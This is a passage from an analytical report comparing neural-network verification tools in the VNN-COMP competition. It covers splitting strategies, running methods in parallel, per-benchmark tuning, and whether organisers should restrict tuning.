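On MalBeWare, SuperSimple leaves almost no queries for a more elaborate method to settle. On CIFAR-100, its attack finds every known counterexample, but its quick proof attempts all fail, partly because the benchmark's designers removed the images that plain CROWN could verify. The safeNLP benchmark alone accounts for more than half of SuperSimple's answers. Excluding it lowers the number of queries SuperSimple settles from 49% to 35% of α,β-CROWN's total, and the number of counterexamples it finds from 85% to 66% of α,β-CROWN's.

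The competition gives no credit for speed, so a slow early stage hardly affects a verifier's score. On the first 45 ACAS Xu queries, all of them unsat, α,β-CROWN took about 2 seconds per query, while NeuralSAT always took at least 11 and NNV at least 18. These minimums suggest that an early stage, probably the search for counterexamples, runs for a fixed time before the proof can finish. All these answers earn the same 10 points because they fall within the 116-second limit. For a user with 10,000 easy queries, nine extra seconds per query add 25 hours.

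### Splitting inputs or splitting neurons

PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, chooses between two kinds of branch and bound. On small networks it splits the input box, using a heuristic called ReCIPH to pick which input to split. On larger ReLU networks it splits neurons and computes the bounds on the graphics card. Halving each of five inputs once produces 32 smaller boxes, which is easy to handle, but halving each of the frog image's 3,072 inputs would produce $2^{3072}$ boxes.

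PyRAT's results mostly fit this pattern. It settled every query on ACAS Xu, LinearizeNN and TLL Verify Bench, which have five, four and two inputs. On CIFAR-100 it proved 88 queries, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. But PyRAT settled only 8 of the 80 queries in LSNC-ReLU, a benchmark about the stability of a flying robot's controller, although those networks have six inputs. The number of inputs is a useful feature for choosing the kind of splitting, but it doesn't guarantee success.

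In the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT's developers also wrote that they could select different modes and set representations depending on the benchmark. In their 2026 entry, they no longer mention this, and they don't give the network size at which PyRAT switches from one kind of splitting to another. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, splits inputs and neurons at the same time, which avoids a choice between the two.

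### Several methods at the same time

Agate is the only one of the 13 entries of 2026 described as running an attack and a proof search on the same query in parallel, as a portfolio would. Its proof search splits the input box and uses interval bounds, the crudest kind. SuperSimple computes tighter bounds, but Agate proved more queries on ACAS Xu, 85 to 54, because splitting works well with five inputs. On safeNLP, which has 30 inputs, the two proved nearly the same number, 162 and 161.

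Agate's attack also seems to have worked, although it earned no points. Agate has 661 errors on safeNLP, where 662 queries have a counterexample. If the errors are the damaged counterexamples that its developer describes, Agate found a counterexample for nearly all of those queries. An attack and a proof search never duplicate each other's answers, but they slow each other down when they share one graphics card. If most counterexamples turn up within a second, running the attack first would be about as good as running both at once.

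α,β-CROWN can also run two methods at once, but they cooperate instead of racing. In the abstract that Wizwand reproduces, the developers of GCP-CROWN, the verifier's method for using general cutting planes, explain that a MIP solver can produce cuts on the CPU while branch and bound runs on the GPU. Each cut can then tighten the bounds of the cases still open. They report that this verified twice as many queries on the oval21 benchmark as the best tool in VNN-COMP 2021. Two independent verifiers on the same machine would use the hardware equally well, but neither could learn from the other. The cooperation requires one program that can use the cuts, which is hard to add to a portfolio of finished tools.

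Marabou came third in 2024 on the machine without a graphics card. Its developers describe a single uniform strategy that combines bounding with a specialised optimisation procedure. Marabou can look like a portfolio because it uses many cores, but an algorithm called Split-and-Conquer divides each query among them, much as Venus does.

Marabou's 2024 version made at least one exception to its uniform strategy. For the vision transformers, it first computed bounds and then passed the query to Gurobi. After the contest, the α,β-CROWN team found that Gurobi could report that no counterexample existed on queries expected to have one. Marabou's developers were still investigating when Brix and colleagues published. Each special path for one benchmark adds code that other benchmarks don't test.

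### Many methods, or no tuning

Vibecheck combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, MILP, optimised slopes in the style of α-CROWN, and branch and bound on the GPU. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, mostly running the model Opus 4.8. It settled 3,108 queries, 56 fewer than the winner. Bak brought years of experience to the project, as he had already built nnenum, which uses star sets, and helps to organise the competition.

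Vibecheck suggests that collecting many methods in one tool now takes much less programming than it used to. It's unclear whether Vibecheck's six methods explain its result, because its entry doesn't describe how the tool chooses among them or how much each contributes, and its main methods closely resemble α,β-CROWN's. Running Vibecheck with one method switched off at a time would show which of the six matter.

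NeuralSAT's developers write that their tool, unlike many others, needs no parameter tuning to work on the competition's benchmarks. It combines bound propagation with a technique from SAT solving. When the search reaches a dead end, the tool records the choices that caused it and avoids repeating that combination. NeuralSAT came last of eight tools in 2024, second in 2025 and fourth in 2026.

These results show that a tool can do well without a settings file for each benchmark. They don't measure how much tuning helps, because NeuralSAT differs in many other ways from its rivals, including NNV, which it beat even though NNV's developers tailor their tool. Calling a tool untuned can also be misleading, because many benchmarks return year after year, and developers who choose default settings after seeing several contests have in effect tuned them to the contest's usual mix of networks.

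### Should teams be allowed to tune?

In 2026 the organisers listed "the reduction of tool tuning" among their ideas for future competitions, but didn't say how they would do it. Less tuning would help users, because someone who has just trained a network has no settings file for it and no expert to write one. Kaulen similarly reports entering SuperSimple to show what people can achieve without a highly specialised verification setup. Tuning also gives an advantage to teams with more time and people, and it makes progress harder to judge, because a higher score may come from better settings instead of a better method.

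Participants can also propose benchmarks, which might give them an advantage in tuning. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the 2026 main track. On those seven, α,β-CROWN scored 644 points out of 700 and Vibecheck scored 646, so there is no sign that the team gained from knowing its own benchmarks better, though this doesn't rule out an advantage over less closely matched rivals.

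There is still a good case for allowing tuning. A team that checks the same kind of network every week would also tune its verifier, so tuned results are the relevant ones for that team. The benchmarks also range from a network with about 100 parameters to one with 138 million. A batch size that suits the smallest network would exceed a graphics card's memory on the largest, and one that suits the largest would leave the card mostly idle on the smallest. If every tool had to run with the same settings on every benchmark, developers would write rules inside the program that adjust the batch size or method to the network, then tune those rules on the same public benchmarks.

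Rules based on network size or the number of inputs would still be an improvement for users, because they also apply to networks outside the competition, while rules based on a benchmark's name don't. The organisers could encourage entrants to switch by including some queries on networks that nobody sees until the tools are final. These networks would have to use layers that most tools support, or the results would mainly measure which tools can read the files.
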